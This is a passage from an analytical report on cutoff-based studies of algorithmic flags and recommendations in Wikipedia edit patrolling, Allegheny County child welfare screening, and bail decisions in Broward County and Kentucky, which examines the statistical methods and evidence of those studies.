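| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% | 29.0 points |

Just below the orange cutoff, patrollers revert edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as edits by registered ones. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 6 just above the cutoff. At the red cutoff, the flag instead raises the odds of a revert somewhat more for unregistered editors.

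ORES itself gives an edit a higher damage score if its author is unregistered. When Halfaker and Geiger scored the same edit twice, the estimated probability of damage was 6.1% with a registered author and 8.8% with an unregistered one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked the scores against volunteers' labels and found a bias against unregistered editors in general. An unregistered editor's contribution is therefore likely to be less harmful than a registered editor's with the same score, which makes the gap below the orange cutoff look worse.

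By contrast, flagging at the yellow cutoff widens the gap between registered editors with and without a user page. It raises the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without one and from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap grows from under 2 percentage points to almost 11. There was no detectable difference at the higher cutoffs, but editors with user pages made only about 1% of the edits near the orange cutoff and an even smaller share near the red.

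TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that editors without user pages may not have been overprofiled in the first place, or that flags replace some social clues and reinforce others. Patrollers might also recognise experienced editors when they open flagged edits and give them the benefit of the doubt, which could be favouritism or good judgement, depending on the quality of the edits. The design cannot settle this, because the cutoff makes flagging nearly random, but not registration or having a user page.

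The estimates at the yellow cutoff are also inconsistent. If the mix of registered and unregistered editors is the same on both sides, the jump for all editors must lie between the two groups' jumps of 5.7 and 9.7 points, but the estimate is nearly 12. Either the mix changes abruptly at the cutoff, which would undermine the comparison, or at least one of the models fits badly. A poor fit is quite possible because each model assumes the same jump in log odds for all 23 editions. Both groups have a clear positive jump, so the flag almost certainly led to more reverts, but the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

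### Undone reverts as a measure of error

To study whether the additional reverts were right, TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a measurable proxy for moderator error. They call a revert controversial if someone other than the original editor or the reverter later undoes it. They reason that community members will reverse sanctions they consider unfair. Near each cutoff, between 3% and 4% of reverts were controversial.

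The proxy misses every mistaken revert that nobody notices or bothers to reverse. A newcomer whose good edit disappears may leave. It also counts some correct reverts as mistakes, because the third person may be a vandal or a participant in an edit war, where people repeatedly undo each other's changes. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* when they trained a successor to ORES on reverts. They removed reverts that the next edit had reverted, because many were good-faith attempts to remove vandalism. The proxy also can't detect the opposite error, damage that patrollers leave in place.

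The third person may also be less willing to restore the original edit if they know it had an orange flag. Fewer people would then undo reverts, even if patrollers were making as many mistakes as before.

Labelling the edits directly would be better. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) describes a tool that volunteers can use to audit edits that ORES rated as damaging but nobody reverted within a year, and edits that it rated as harmless but somebody reverted. The tool covers 35.6 million edits to English Wikipedia from 2019. A study of a cutoff would need labels for a random sample of edits from both sides, including those on which the score and the patrollers agree. The labellers shouldn't see the flag, the editor's name or what happened to the edit afterwards.

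For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that a third person undid fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange cutoff and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red cutoff. The estimated change at the yellow cutoff was too small to distinguish from zero, as were the estimated changes at all three cutoffs for editors without user pages.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues report two seemingly conflicting intervals for the orange result. The odds fall by between 3% and 15%, but the interval in percentage points runs from a fall of 0.55 to a rise of 0.27, so it includes zero. In this model, the odds and the percentage at the cutoff always move in the same direction. The percentage-point interval is probably wider because it treats the uncertainty in the two rates as separate, although most of it is shared. The odds are the better test, and they show a small fall.

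### Why a lower share of undone reverts can mislead

The fall doesn't imply that flagging lowers the false positive rate, the share of good edits that patrollers revert, although TeBlunthuis and colleagues take it as evidence that it does. Continuity makes the edits just above and just below the cutoff comparable as a whole, but the flag changes which of them patrollers revert, so the reverted edits aren't necessarily comparable.

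At the orange cutoff, patrollers revert 33.5% of edits by unregistered editors when the edits are not flagged and 50.2% when they are. If a flag never prevents a revert, the 50.2% consists of the 33.5% that would be reverted anyway and another 16.7% reverted only because of the flag. The 3.08% and 2.81% figures therefore describe different sets of edits, the second larger than the first.

The way around this is to count undone reverts as a share of all edits, reverted or not:

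- without a flag, 33.5% × 3.08% = 1.0% of edits;
- with a flag, 50.2% × 2.81% = 1.4% of edits.

The flag thus makes an unregistered editor's contribution over a third more likely to receive a revert that someone later undoes. The calculation is rough because it combines two separate models, but the increase is fairly robust. With the largest fall in the undone share and the smallest jump in reverts that the reported intervals allow, the second figure is still 1.2%.

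Under the continuity assumption, the share of good edits is the same just above and just below the cutoff. If undone reverts are a fair measure of mistaken reverts, the false positive rate must therefore rise in the same proportion as undone reverts per edit. The orange flag thus increased the false positive rate, by the researchers' own definition and proxy.

The share of reverts that people undo can fall even if patrollers are no more accurate on any edit. Suppose that, with or without a flag, people undo 3.08% of the original 33.5 reverts per 100 edits, which is 1.03 undone reverts. The total with a flag is 1.41, so the other 0.38 must come from the 16.7 reverts that the flag adds. People would then be undoing 2.3% of the added reverts, and this lower rate brings down the average.

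We can't tell from the data whether this happened. Anywhere from none to all of the 1.41 undone reverts could be among the original 33.5, which means that between 0% and 4.2% of those were undone. So the flag could have made people more likely or less likely to undo the reverts that patrollers would have made anyway.

The orange flag led to about 17 more reverts per 100 edits, and third parties undid only about 0.4 of these on balance. These results don't show that the flag did harm, and readers benefited if most of the other reverts removed real damage. The harm from mistaken reverts is unknown because nobody knows how many go unnoticed.

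At the red cutoff, the same calculation gives about 2.4% without a flag and 2.3% with one, which is almost no change. This uses the revert rates for all editors, but 94% of the edits there come from unregistered editors. At the yellow cutoff, reverts of unregistered editors rise by about two-fifths while the share of those reverts that people undo barely changes, so undone reverts per edit rise there too.

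The problem arises with any measure defined only for cases where someone acted, such as the share of police searches that find something or the share of overrides that prove correct. If a flag prompts more searches or overrides, it changes which cases are in the denominator. Researchers can avoid this by using an outcome defined for every case, such as whether a reviewer wrongly overrode the recommendation, which is "no" when there was no override.

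### Bots at the red cutoff

The jump at the red cutoff includes reverts by bots as well as by people. TeBlunthuis and colleagues knew of bots on some language editions that automatically revert edits above this cutoff. Excluding edits made by bots still leaves in the human edits that bots reverted. Where a bot starts reverting at the same score that triggers the red flag, the jump combines the bot's effect with the flag's effect on human reviewers.

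Halfaker and Geiger describe one such bot, PatruBOT, which a volunteer built to revert any edit to Spanish Wikipedia whose ORES score exceeded a cutoff. Editors were soon asking the ORES team why ORES gave their edits bad scores. The cutoff was too low. Spanish Wikipedians checked the reverts together and agreed that the bot made too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked its account. SeroBOT, which used a higher cutoff, replaced it in 2018.

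A bot with its own cutoff creates a jump there rather than at the flag's cutoff. That jump can still distort the estimate if the two cutoffs are within 0.03 of each other, because the line is then fitted across it. Tools without a cutoff are less of a concern. Huggle, a program for patrollers, uses the ORES score as one input to its own model and lists edits from most to least suspicious, so it shouldn't produce a jump at any particular ORES score.

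Researchers could isolate the human response by counting only reverts by human accounts or by dropping the editions where these bots operate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead place less weight on the red cutoff and report that their conclusions about fairness are similar without it.

### Attention taken from unflagged edits

Flagged edits may take patrollers' time away from unflagged ones, as in the office queue described at the start of the report. The problem is more serious on Wikipedia because the flags exist to redirect attention.

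Suppose that before the flags existed, patrollers reverted 35% of edits with scores near the orange cutoff. (This figure is invented.) With the flags, they revert about 25% just below the cutoff and 47% just above it. The jump is 22 points, but introducing the flags raised the revert rate by only 12 points for flagged edits and lowered it by 10 for unflagged ones. If the earlier rate had been 25%, the flags would have raised the rate for flagged edits by the full 22 points and left the rate for unflagged ones unchanged. The data at the cutoff would look the same in both cases. Patrollers might even have reverted more edits on both sides of the cutoff than before, if the flags saved them enough time.

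The finding about registration has the same weakness. The gap between registered and unregistered editors is smaller above the orange cutoff than below it, but this doesn't prove that introducing flags reduced the gap overall. Patrollers may have responded to the flags by no longer looking at unflagged edits unless they noticed an IP address, in which case the flags partly caused the gap below the cutoff.

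TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare reverts before and after the introduction of ORES, but revert rates varied too much over time. They recommend planned field experiments. One option would be to introduce flags on language editions in random order and compare the early editions with the late ones, counting reverts at every score.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has since planned something a little like this. On Phabricator, its public task tracker, staff proposed adding newer filters to more editions in batches. They also predicted that people who used a new moderator dashboard would patrol more edits than people without access to it. Comparing these groups would address the effect of introducing a tool, but people who choose to use a dashboard may already be keener patrollers, and a count of patrolled edits doesn't show whether unflagged damage gets less attention.

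TeBlunthuis and colleagues also question whether flags should depend on cutoffs, since two nearly identical edits get very different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. They point to Huggle's ordered list as a fairer design. An ordered list would also remove the discontinuity their study relied on.

### What has changed since

Wikimedia scheduled the switch from the ORES servers to a newer platform, Lift Wing, for September 2023. Lift Wing can still run the old damage models, and it also hosts "revert risk" models, which predict whether somebody will revert an edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested one of the revert risk models on a week of edits. It ranked a randomly chosen reverted edit above a randomly chosen unreverted one 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES. It was also less biased against unregistered editors. Patrollers reverted them about 8 times as often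 as registered editors, while the new model predicted reverts for them about 9.5 times as often and ORES about 20 times as often.

The new models are trained to predict reverts, so their training target includes patrollers' mistakes. These mistakes also affect the cutoffs, which were calculated from the same kind of data. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists cutoffs that engineers calculated in late 2025 for more than 200 language editions, generally chosen so that the filter would flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. The cutoff was 0.56 for German and 0.78 for Japanese. Only about 18% of the German edits above the cutoff had been reverted.

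On some wikis, software now decides whether to revert an edit. Automoderator reverts any edit whose revert-risk score is above a cutoff that the local community can set (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2024). A jump in outcomes at that cutoff would mainly measure the effect of automatic reverts rather than human review.

*Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reports that English Wikipedia now shows people who edit without logging in under a temporary name, such as "~2025-01234-78", instead of an IP address. Patrollers can still tell that these editors are unregistered, but they may react differently to a temporary name than to an IP address, so the gaps that TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured may have changed.

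## Mandatory supervisor approval in Allegheny County child welfare

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses an algorithm to score reports about children made to its child welfare hotline. Above a cutoff score, the county investigates by default, and overriding that default requires a supervisor's approval, whereas Wikipedia patrollers can ignore a flag freely.

### The hotline decision and the score

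Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and others report concerns about children, and each report becomes a *referral*. The law requires the county to investigate referrals that allege abuse as the state defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. These discretionary referrals make up 85% of the sample in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

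For each referral, a call screener recommends whether to *screen it in*, which starts an investigation, or *screen it out*, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Between 2010 and 2019 the county screened in 44% of referrals. When a referral is screened in, an investigator visits the home, speaks to people who know the family and must finish within 60 days. In severe cases a court orders the child's removal.

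Since August 2016, screeners have also consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates risk from county records such as earlier referrals, time in jail and use of behavioural health services. Screeners could already look up these records but often lacked the time to read them all.

The first version of the tool used two models. The placement model estimated the probability that a child would be living away from home, for example in foster care, within two years. The re-referral model estimated the probability that someone would report the child again if the county screened the referral out. The tool converted each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest number that either model gave to any child on the referral.

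The tool also labelled a referral a "mandatory screen-in" if any child on it had a placement score of 18 or more. Despite the name, staff could still screen the referral out with a supervisor's approval. A high re-referral score didn't trigger the label, so a screener could see a score of 20 on a referral without the label.

The county dropped the re-referral model in version 2, introduced in late 2018, partly because custody disputes could produce high scores. Under the new rule, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number if the highest score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. A supervisor who wants to screen the referral out must document the reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe version 3, which followed in July 2019, as the most recent version and give the same high-risk rule. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page,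 *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but doesn't state a cutoff.

Under version 2, each score covers 5% of child records, so scores of 18 to 20 cover 15%. But Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol. This is probably because a referral takes the highest score among its children, so a family with several children has several chances to reach 18.

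### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

For a time after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this glitch to study whether staff noticed the errors. They recalculated the scores for referrals up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores screeners had seen.

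Staff overrode the mandatory label about a third of the time, screening in only 66% of the referrals that carried it. Where the label appeared by mistake, they screened in 57%. They also seemed to recognise scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners still had the details of the call and could see the correct records in the county's data system.

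A later paper on the same data by the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complicates this picture. They could partly predict how wrong a referral's score would be from its characteristics, so the glitch was not random. This makes sense, since a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no record. Families with wrong scores therefore differed from other families with the same correct score, and staff might have treated them differently even if the tool had worked.

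After investigation, families whom staff had screened in despite a displayed score that was too low were more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened than families with the same correct score and no error. This suggests screeners were right to worry about these families. But it also means the recalculated score doesn't capture all the differences between the groups, so the glitch is a poor substitute for an experiment.

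The evidence on mistaken labels is even weaker, because the later paper reports only 41 such referrals. The 57% rate therefore has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the true rate may be no different from 66%. Comparing mistaken labels with correct ones also doesn't show the label's effect, because the correctly labelled families were at higher risk and staff had more reason to investigate them.

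Compared with unlabelled referrals that had similar correct scores, which is a better comparison, Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a mistaken label and its inflated score multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. Investigations of the mislabelled referrals were also less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the paper's strict threshold for significance, but they are weak evidence that the label sometimes led staff to investigate families unnecessarily. The first paper's conclusion that people correct the machine is therefore better supported for scores that were too low than for mistaken labels.

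All this evidence comes from the glitch. None of it comes from comparing referrals just below the cutoff with referrals just above it.

### What the jump at 18 would measure

A cutoff study of version 1 would use the highest placement score among the children on each discretionary referral. It should use the score the tool calculated during the call, because that score triggered the label. With recalculated scores, some referrals above the cutoff would have no label and some below it would have one, which would shrink the jump at the cutoff.

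The study would then estimate the jump in the share of referrals that staff screen in, which is the combined effect of the label and the approval requirement. The label might convince a screener that a child is in danger, while the requirement makes screening out more trouble whatever the screener believes. Supervisors already reviewed recommendations before the tool existed, so the rule mainly adds an explicit decision to depart from the default. Because the label and the requirement begin at the same score, comparing referrals on either side of the cutoff can't separate their effects. The county could separate them with an experiment that showed the label on every high-scoring referral but required special approval for only a random half.

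The displayed number can also influence the screener. In version 1, it usually changed from 17 to 18 at the cutoff, unless the re-referral score was higher. If the re-referral score was 19, for example, the screener saw a 19 whether the placement score was 17 or 18, so a study of only those referrals would exclude the effect of the number. Since version 2, the display has changed from a 17 to a warning at the cutoff, and the jump includes the effect of that change.

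The next step is to estimate the jump in a later outcome, such as the share of children with an injury. Dividing this jump by the jump in screening gives the effect of an investigation on the compliers, the children whom staff would investigate only because of the flag.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the flag affects injuries only through investigation. It is more plausible here than in many systems because investigators and caseworkers never see the score and work in different offices from the screeners.

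Because the label depends on the highest score in a referral, a child with a score of 6 gets it if a brother or sister has an 18. Researchers who use each child's own score would find labelled children on both sides of the cutoff. They should instead give every child the referral's highest score and account for the correlation between siblings' outcomes. The estimated effect then applies to families whose highest-scoring child is at the cutoff, although their other children may have much lower scores.

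### Fewer injuries just above the cutoff

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above and just below the threshold at which investigation becomes the default. Rittenhouse's 2026 paper on racial disparities identifies this as the high-risk protocol threshold. In the two months after the referral, children just above it had fewer injuries and received more preventive care. Investigations also made a parent more likely to go to jail. The analysis suggests that the investigation itself, rather than a child's removal or a parent's arrest, improved children's health.

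This is much more direct evidence about the rule than the glitch provides. It suggests that, on average, the extra investigations prompted by the flag protected children from injury. It doesn't show whether staff were right to screen out the flagged referrals they still rejected. Recorded injuries could also have fallen because parents under investigation avoided hospitals, but the rise in preventive care makes this less likely.

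The jump at the cutoff may overstate the label's benefit to the county as a whole, because labelled families may take investigators' time from unlabelled ones. Fogliato and colleagues found that after the tool's launch, staff screened in 77% of referrals whose correct score called for the label, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. They attribute the fairly stable overall screen-in rate to the limited number of cases the county can investigate. The jump may likewise overstate a flag's benefit on Wikipedia.

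*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in another county that gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for randomly chosen families, without a mandatory threshold. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more children with high scores. The researchers' simulations suggest that requiring teams to investigate high-scoring children would probably have done worse than leaving the choice to them.

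The two studies can both be right, because an investigation may help a child at Allegheny's cutoff and still do less good than the investigation it displaces. To find out whether it does less good, the county would need to know what happened to the families it stopped investigating, including those with scores far below 18.

### Foster care as a measure of error

Placement outside the home, the outcome the model predicts, is hard to use as a measure of screening decisions because screening affects placement. A court's later removal of a screened-out child can suggest that the screener made a mistake. But an investigation gives officials a chance to find danger and ask a court to act, while a child whose referral they screen out will usually be removed only if somebody makes another report.

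Suppose that 10 of every 100 children at the cutoff live in dangerous homes, that half of the investigations of dangerous homes lead to removal, and that screeners can't tell which homes are dangerous. If they screen in 53 of the 100 children, there will be about 2.7 removals (53 × 0.10 × 0.5). If the flag raises the number screened in to 68, there will be 3.4. Removals rise by over a quarter, although the homes are no more dangerous. It would be wrong to conclude from this rise that the flag hurt children or that it improved screeners' judgement. An investigation may also prevent a removal by bringing the family help.

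Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated a tool in Northampton County through a randomised experiment with 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors had access to the tool's risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care. Randomisation made the groups comparable, so a difference in the children's initial danger doesn't explain the extra placements.

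Rittenhouse and colleagues evaluate the Allegheny tool by comparing screening decisions before and after its launch, using foster care placement as the outcome. They count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and a child on it enters foster care within six months, and a false positive when staff screen in a referral and no child on it does. Among the highest-scoring referrals, false negatives fell and false positives rose. One would expect both changes if the protocol made staff screen in more of these referrals, even if staff got no better at choosing between them, because a screened-in referral can be a false positive but not a false negative, whatever the investigation achieves.

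Across all scores, false negatives fell by 22% for referrals of White children and 11% for referrals of Black children, and false positives fell by 4% for both. The fall in both kinds of error is more persuasive, because investigating more families would by itself tend to raise false positives. But this evidence still relies on an outcome that investigations help to produce. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county.

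Hospital records are a better outcome because they don't depend on the county's decision to remove a child. They are also somewhat related to the risk in question. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children on high-risk referrals as for others. However, hospital records miss neglect that never leads to a visit, and most of these referrals allege neglect.

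### No referrals between 17 and 18

A more basic problem for estimation is that the displayed scores are whole numbers. Regression discontinuity relies on cases that get ever closer to the cutoff, but no referral has a score between 17 and 18. Researchers see staff decisions at 18 only with the label, so they have to estimate what staff would have done without it from the trend at lower scores.

Directly comparing cases scored 17 and 18 would not isolate the effect of mandatory approval. A score of 17 covers children between the 80th and 85th percentiles of predicted risk, and 18 covers those between the 85th and 90th, so staff would probably investigate more of the second group even without the rule. For the same reason, it would be hard to justify treating the few cases closest to the cutoff as if chance had assigned them, an approach described in *Comparing Inference Approaches for RD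 Designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare, 2017).

In an invented example, staff screen in 47% of referrals with a score of 16, 50% with a score of 17 and 68% with a score of 18. The rate rises by 18 percentage points between the last two scores. A straight line through the first two rates predicts 53% at a score of 18 without the label, which reduces the estimated effect to 15 percentage points. If the true rate without the label is 55%, because concern rises faster at high scores, the effect is only 13 percentage points.

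Write m(s) for the share that staff would screen in at score s without the label. The straight line predicts 2m(17) − m(16) at 18, so its error is

m(18) − 2m(17) + m(16).

This error is the difference between the last step in the trend and the step before it. More referrals would make the estimates of m(16) and m(17) more precise, but m(18) would still be unobserved. A narrower bandwidth can't reduce the error either, because the scores are whole numbers and researchers can't get closer than one point to the cutoff.

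Kolesár and Rothe (2018), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, propose stating a limit on how sharply the trend may bend. If its second derivative never exceeds K in either direction, the error of the straight-line prediction above can't exceed K. With a K of 2 percentage points, even unlimited data would only narrow the effect in the example to between 13 and 17 points.

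Real data add sampling noise, so the confidence interval has to allow for both. It takes the form

estimate ± k × standard error,

where k depends on the ratio of the largest possible bias to the standard error. If the bias is zero, k is the usual 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the largest bias equals the standard error, k is about 2.65. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval in the example runs from 9.7 to 20.3 points, compared with 11.1 to 18.9 for the ordinary one. Kolesár and Rothe also warn against a once-common remedy, which groups cases by score when calculating standard errors. It doesn't solve the problem and can make the intervals too narrow.

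The result depends on K, which can't be estimated from the data because the trend could bend sharply where nobody can observe it. Researchers have to justify a value and show how the result changes with other values. Allegheny has unusually good evidence for this choice because researchers have calculated scores for referrals from before August 2016, when there was no label. Screening rates at scores of 16, 17 and 18 in that period show how much the trend used to bend. These rates are only a guide, since the tool may have changed how staff handle referrals at every score.

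Allegheny also has only three distinct scores above the cutoff: 18, 19 and 20. The US Department of Labor's guidelines for reviewing regression discontinuity studies (2024) generally call for at least four.

The best solution is to use the probability the tool calculates before converting it to a whole-number score. Researchers could take the highest placement probability on each referral and compare families just below the value that produces an 18 with families just above it. Predicted risk would then be almost the same on both sides, and the estimate would depend much less on the assumed trend.

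Fogliato and colleagues reject regression discontinuity for this tool because its inputs are discrete. This means that even the underlying scores are not truly continuous, and families on either side of a threshold may differ in important ways. The objection is strong for the whole-number scores from 1 to 20. For the probabilities, its strength depends on how many distinct values lie near the cutoff. The formula in version 2 gives weight to 126 predictors, which can combine in a very large number of ways. But the comparison could still mislead if many referrals just above the cutoff share one value because they describe the same common type of family. The county could check this by counting the distinct probabilities near the cutoff and comparing the families' characteristics on each side.

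## Bail recommendations in Kentucky and risk categories in Broward County

A high score in Allegheny County changes the default, but American judges who set bail usually get only a risk category such as "moderate" or "high", sometimes with a recommendation, and they are free to ignore both. Bail is the set of conditions under which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. A judge may release a defendant on a promise to return to court or may demand money first, and defendants who can't pay stay in jail.

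### Risk categories in Broward County

Judges in Broward County, Florida, have used a commercial tool called COMPAS. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), it gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, studied the boundaries between risk categories in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018). Defendants just above and just below a boundary have nearly the same predicted risk, but judges see different labels for them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites Cowgill's work as evidence that a change of label has a causal effect on criminal proceedings.

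If detention jumps at the boundary between low and medium, the label has made judges treat similar defendants differently. The jump doesn't show what judges would do without COMPAS, because "medium" may make them harsher than usual or "low" more lenient. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* addresses that question for sentencing, using over ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted the tool.

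The score also changes from 4 to 5 at this boundary, so a judge who sees both the number and the label may be reacting to either. Between 3 and 4 the number rises but the label stays the same, so a similar jump there would suggest that judges are reacting to the number. COMPAS also produces a continuous raw score, which lets researchers compare defendants much closer to a boundary than Allegheny's whole-number scores allow.

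*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) quotes Cowgill's point that longer detention before trial itself affects what defendants do later, including whether they reoffend. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, note that earlier research similarly found that longer prison sentences may raise the chance of rearrest, either because people commit more crime afterwards or because the police watch them more closely.

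A label can look more accurate than it is if it leads to detention and detention raises the risk of rearrest. Suppose 40% of defendants on either side of the boundary would be rearrested if the labels had no consequences. The medium label causes judges to detain 20 more out of every 100 defendants, and detention raises those defendants' risk of rearrest by 10 percentage points. The rearrest rate is then 42% just above the boundary and 40% just below it. Someone checking the tool against rearrest records would conclude that it had detected an existing difference in risk, although the label caused that difference by increasing detention.

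### From a prediction to a recommendation

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a risk label, which is only a prediction, can be turned into a recommended action. Most organisations introduce labels and recommendations together, which makes it hard to know which of them changed people's decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found an exception in Kentucky, where judges received the predictions before the recommendations.

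Kentucky's tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant charged with a new offence while another case was pending got 7 points, and one with a prior felony conviction got 1. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court employee, the pretrial officer, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The judge heard about the alleged incident and could hear the risk level but not the number of points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

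The state law HB463 took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, which Albright calls *lenient bail*. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In a policy brief that uses Kentucky as a case study, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

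The legislature was asking judges to grant lenient bail much more often. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that to keep leniency at its old level, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. The predictions would be the same with a cutoff of 4 or 14, so the choice between them was purely political.

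### Two changes at one cutoff

After June 2011, defendants with 13 points were labeled moderate risk and recommended for lenient bail, while those with 14 points were labeled high risk and had no recommendation. A simple estimate of the jump at this cutoff would therefore combine the effects of the label and the recommendation.

A third difference was that the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60% across the cutoff. Covariate balance checks are meant to detect such jumps, which would be a serious problem in an ordinary regression discontinuity.

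Albright's solution was to use the months before the law. The label and the difference in felony records were already there, but the recommendation wasn't. Let R be the effect of the recommendation on the rate of lenient bail, L the effect of a moderate rather than a high label, and F the effect of the difference in felony records. The recommendation applies *below* the cutoff, so each jump here is the rate on the moderate side minus the rate on the high side:

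jump after the law = R + L + F

jump before the law = L + F

jump after − jump before = R.

This is a *difference-in-discontinuities* design, which Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano introduced in a 2016 study of fiscal rules. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

| | Lenient bail, moderate side | Lenient bail, high side | Jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the law | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
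| After the law | 33% | 21% | 12 points |

The recommendation raised lenient bail by 12 − 4 = 8 points. Judges also became slightly more lenient in general, as the 4-point rise on the high side of the cutoff shows, but the subtraction removes any change that affects both sides equally.

The design assumes that anything else that changes at the cutoff has the same effect in both periods, which is a weaker assumption than that nothing else changes there. If the label's effect in the example had grown from 4 points to 7 for some other reason, the recommendation would account for only 5 of the 8 points. Albright shows that the rise in felony convictions at the cutoff was nearly identical before and after the law. This suggests that defendants on the two sides of the cutoff differed in much the same way in both periods, but judges could still have started to treat a felony record differently.

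Another provision of HB463 directed police to issue citations for many misdemeanours instead of making arrests, which could have changed which defendants reached a judge. Albright removed every offence covered by that provision, so the remaining cases involve offences that could lead to arrest throughout the period.

Manipulation would be harder to deal with. A defendant without a verified local address got 2 points, and officers had to reach people who could confirm the address. An officer who wanted a defendant released might try harder to do so when the total stood at 14. Subtracting the earlier jump wouldn't remove this effect, because officers had less reason to manipulate scores before a recommendation depended on them. Comparing the number of cases at each score near the cutoff before and after June 2011 would be a useful check for manipulation.

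### What the recommendation changed

The data cover initial bail decisions by district judges from March 18, 2011, when the state last adjusted the checklist, to June 30, 2013. Albright describes a sample of about 131,000 cases, although the main regression table lists 142,466. Court records contain only the risk levels, so Albright reconstructed each defendant's points from the answers to the questions.

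The table gives the estimated jumps at both boundaries between risk levels, in percentage points of lenient bail:

| Boundary | What judges hear differently after the law | Jump before | Jump after | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate–high | label and recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low–moderate | label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 (not significant) |

After the law, judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, at the moderate–high cutoff. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of that rate. Using only the data from after the law would have given an estimate of 12.7 percentage points, about twice as large.

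Albright also estimates the effect for all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, using high-risk cases to show how bail would have changed without the recommendation. Lenient bail rose by about 16 points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, an increase of roughly half. The effect was clear at every score from 0 to 13 and mostly between 10 and 20 points. This comparison does not need a cutoff, but it assumes that bail decisions for the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. They did so before the law, but less than three months of data are available from that period.

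The data from before the law also show which side of the cutoff accounts for the jump. This was unclear on Wikipedia, where the jump could have come from more attention to flagged edits or less attention to the others. In Kentucky, the rate of lenient bail rose for moderate-risk defendants after the law but barely changed for high-risk defendants, so judges evidently didn't take the absence of a recommendation as a hint to be harsher.

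The 6.5 is the weakest number in the table because it comes from trends fitted through several scores in a short period with few cases (only 22 cases before the law had a score of 18). Before the law, about 18% of cases with 13 points got lenient bail. The stable rates for high-risk cases suggest that the rate at 14 points was then close to its later 16%. If so, the raw gap between the two scores was only about 2 percentage points, and the recommendation's effect would be about 10 percentage points, close to the 10.1 that Albright's other method gives for a score of 13. The true effect near the cutoff may well be larger than 6.2.

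### Had judges been using the risk levels?

HB463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges had never asked for it, they began receiving a new prediction as well as a new recommendation, and part of the 6.2 points is the effect of the prediction rather than the recommendation.

Some plausibly hadn't. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews with judges about a later tool, the Public Safety Assessment. One judge "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and looked at the details of the case instead. Others deferred to the recommendation.

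Kentucky's records don't show what judges and officers discussed on the telephone. Albright infers it from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Let ω be the share of cases in which judges used the risk level before the law. If the label has an effect of K points at this boundary when judges use it, then the jump should be ωK before the law and K afterwards. Dividing one by the other gives

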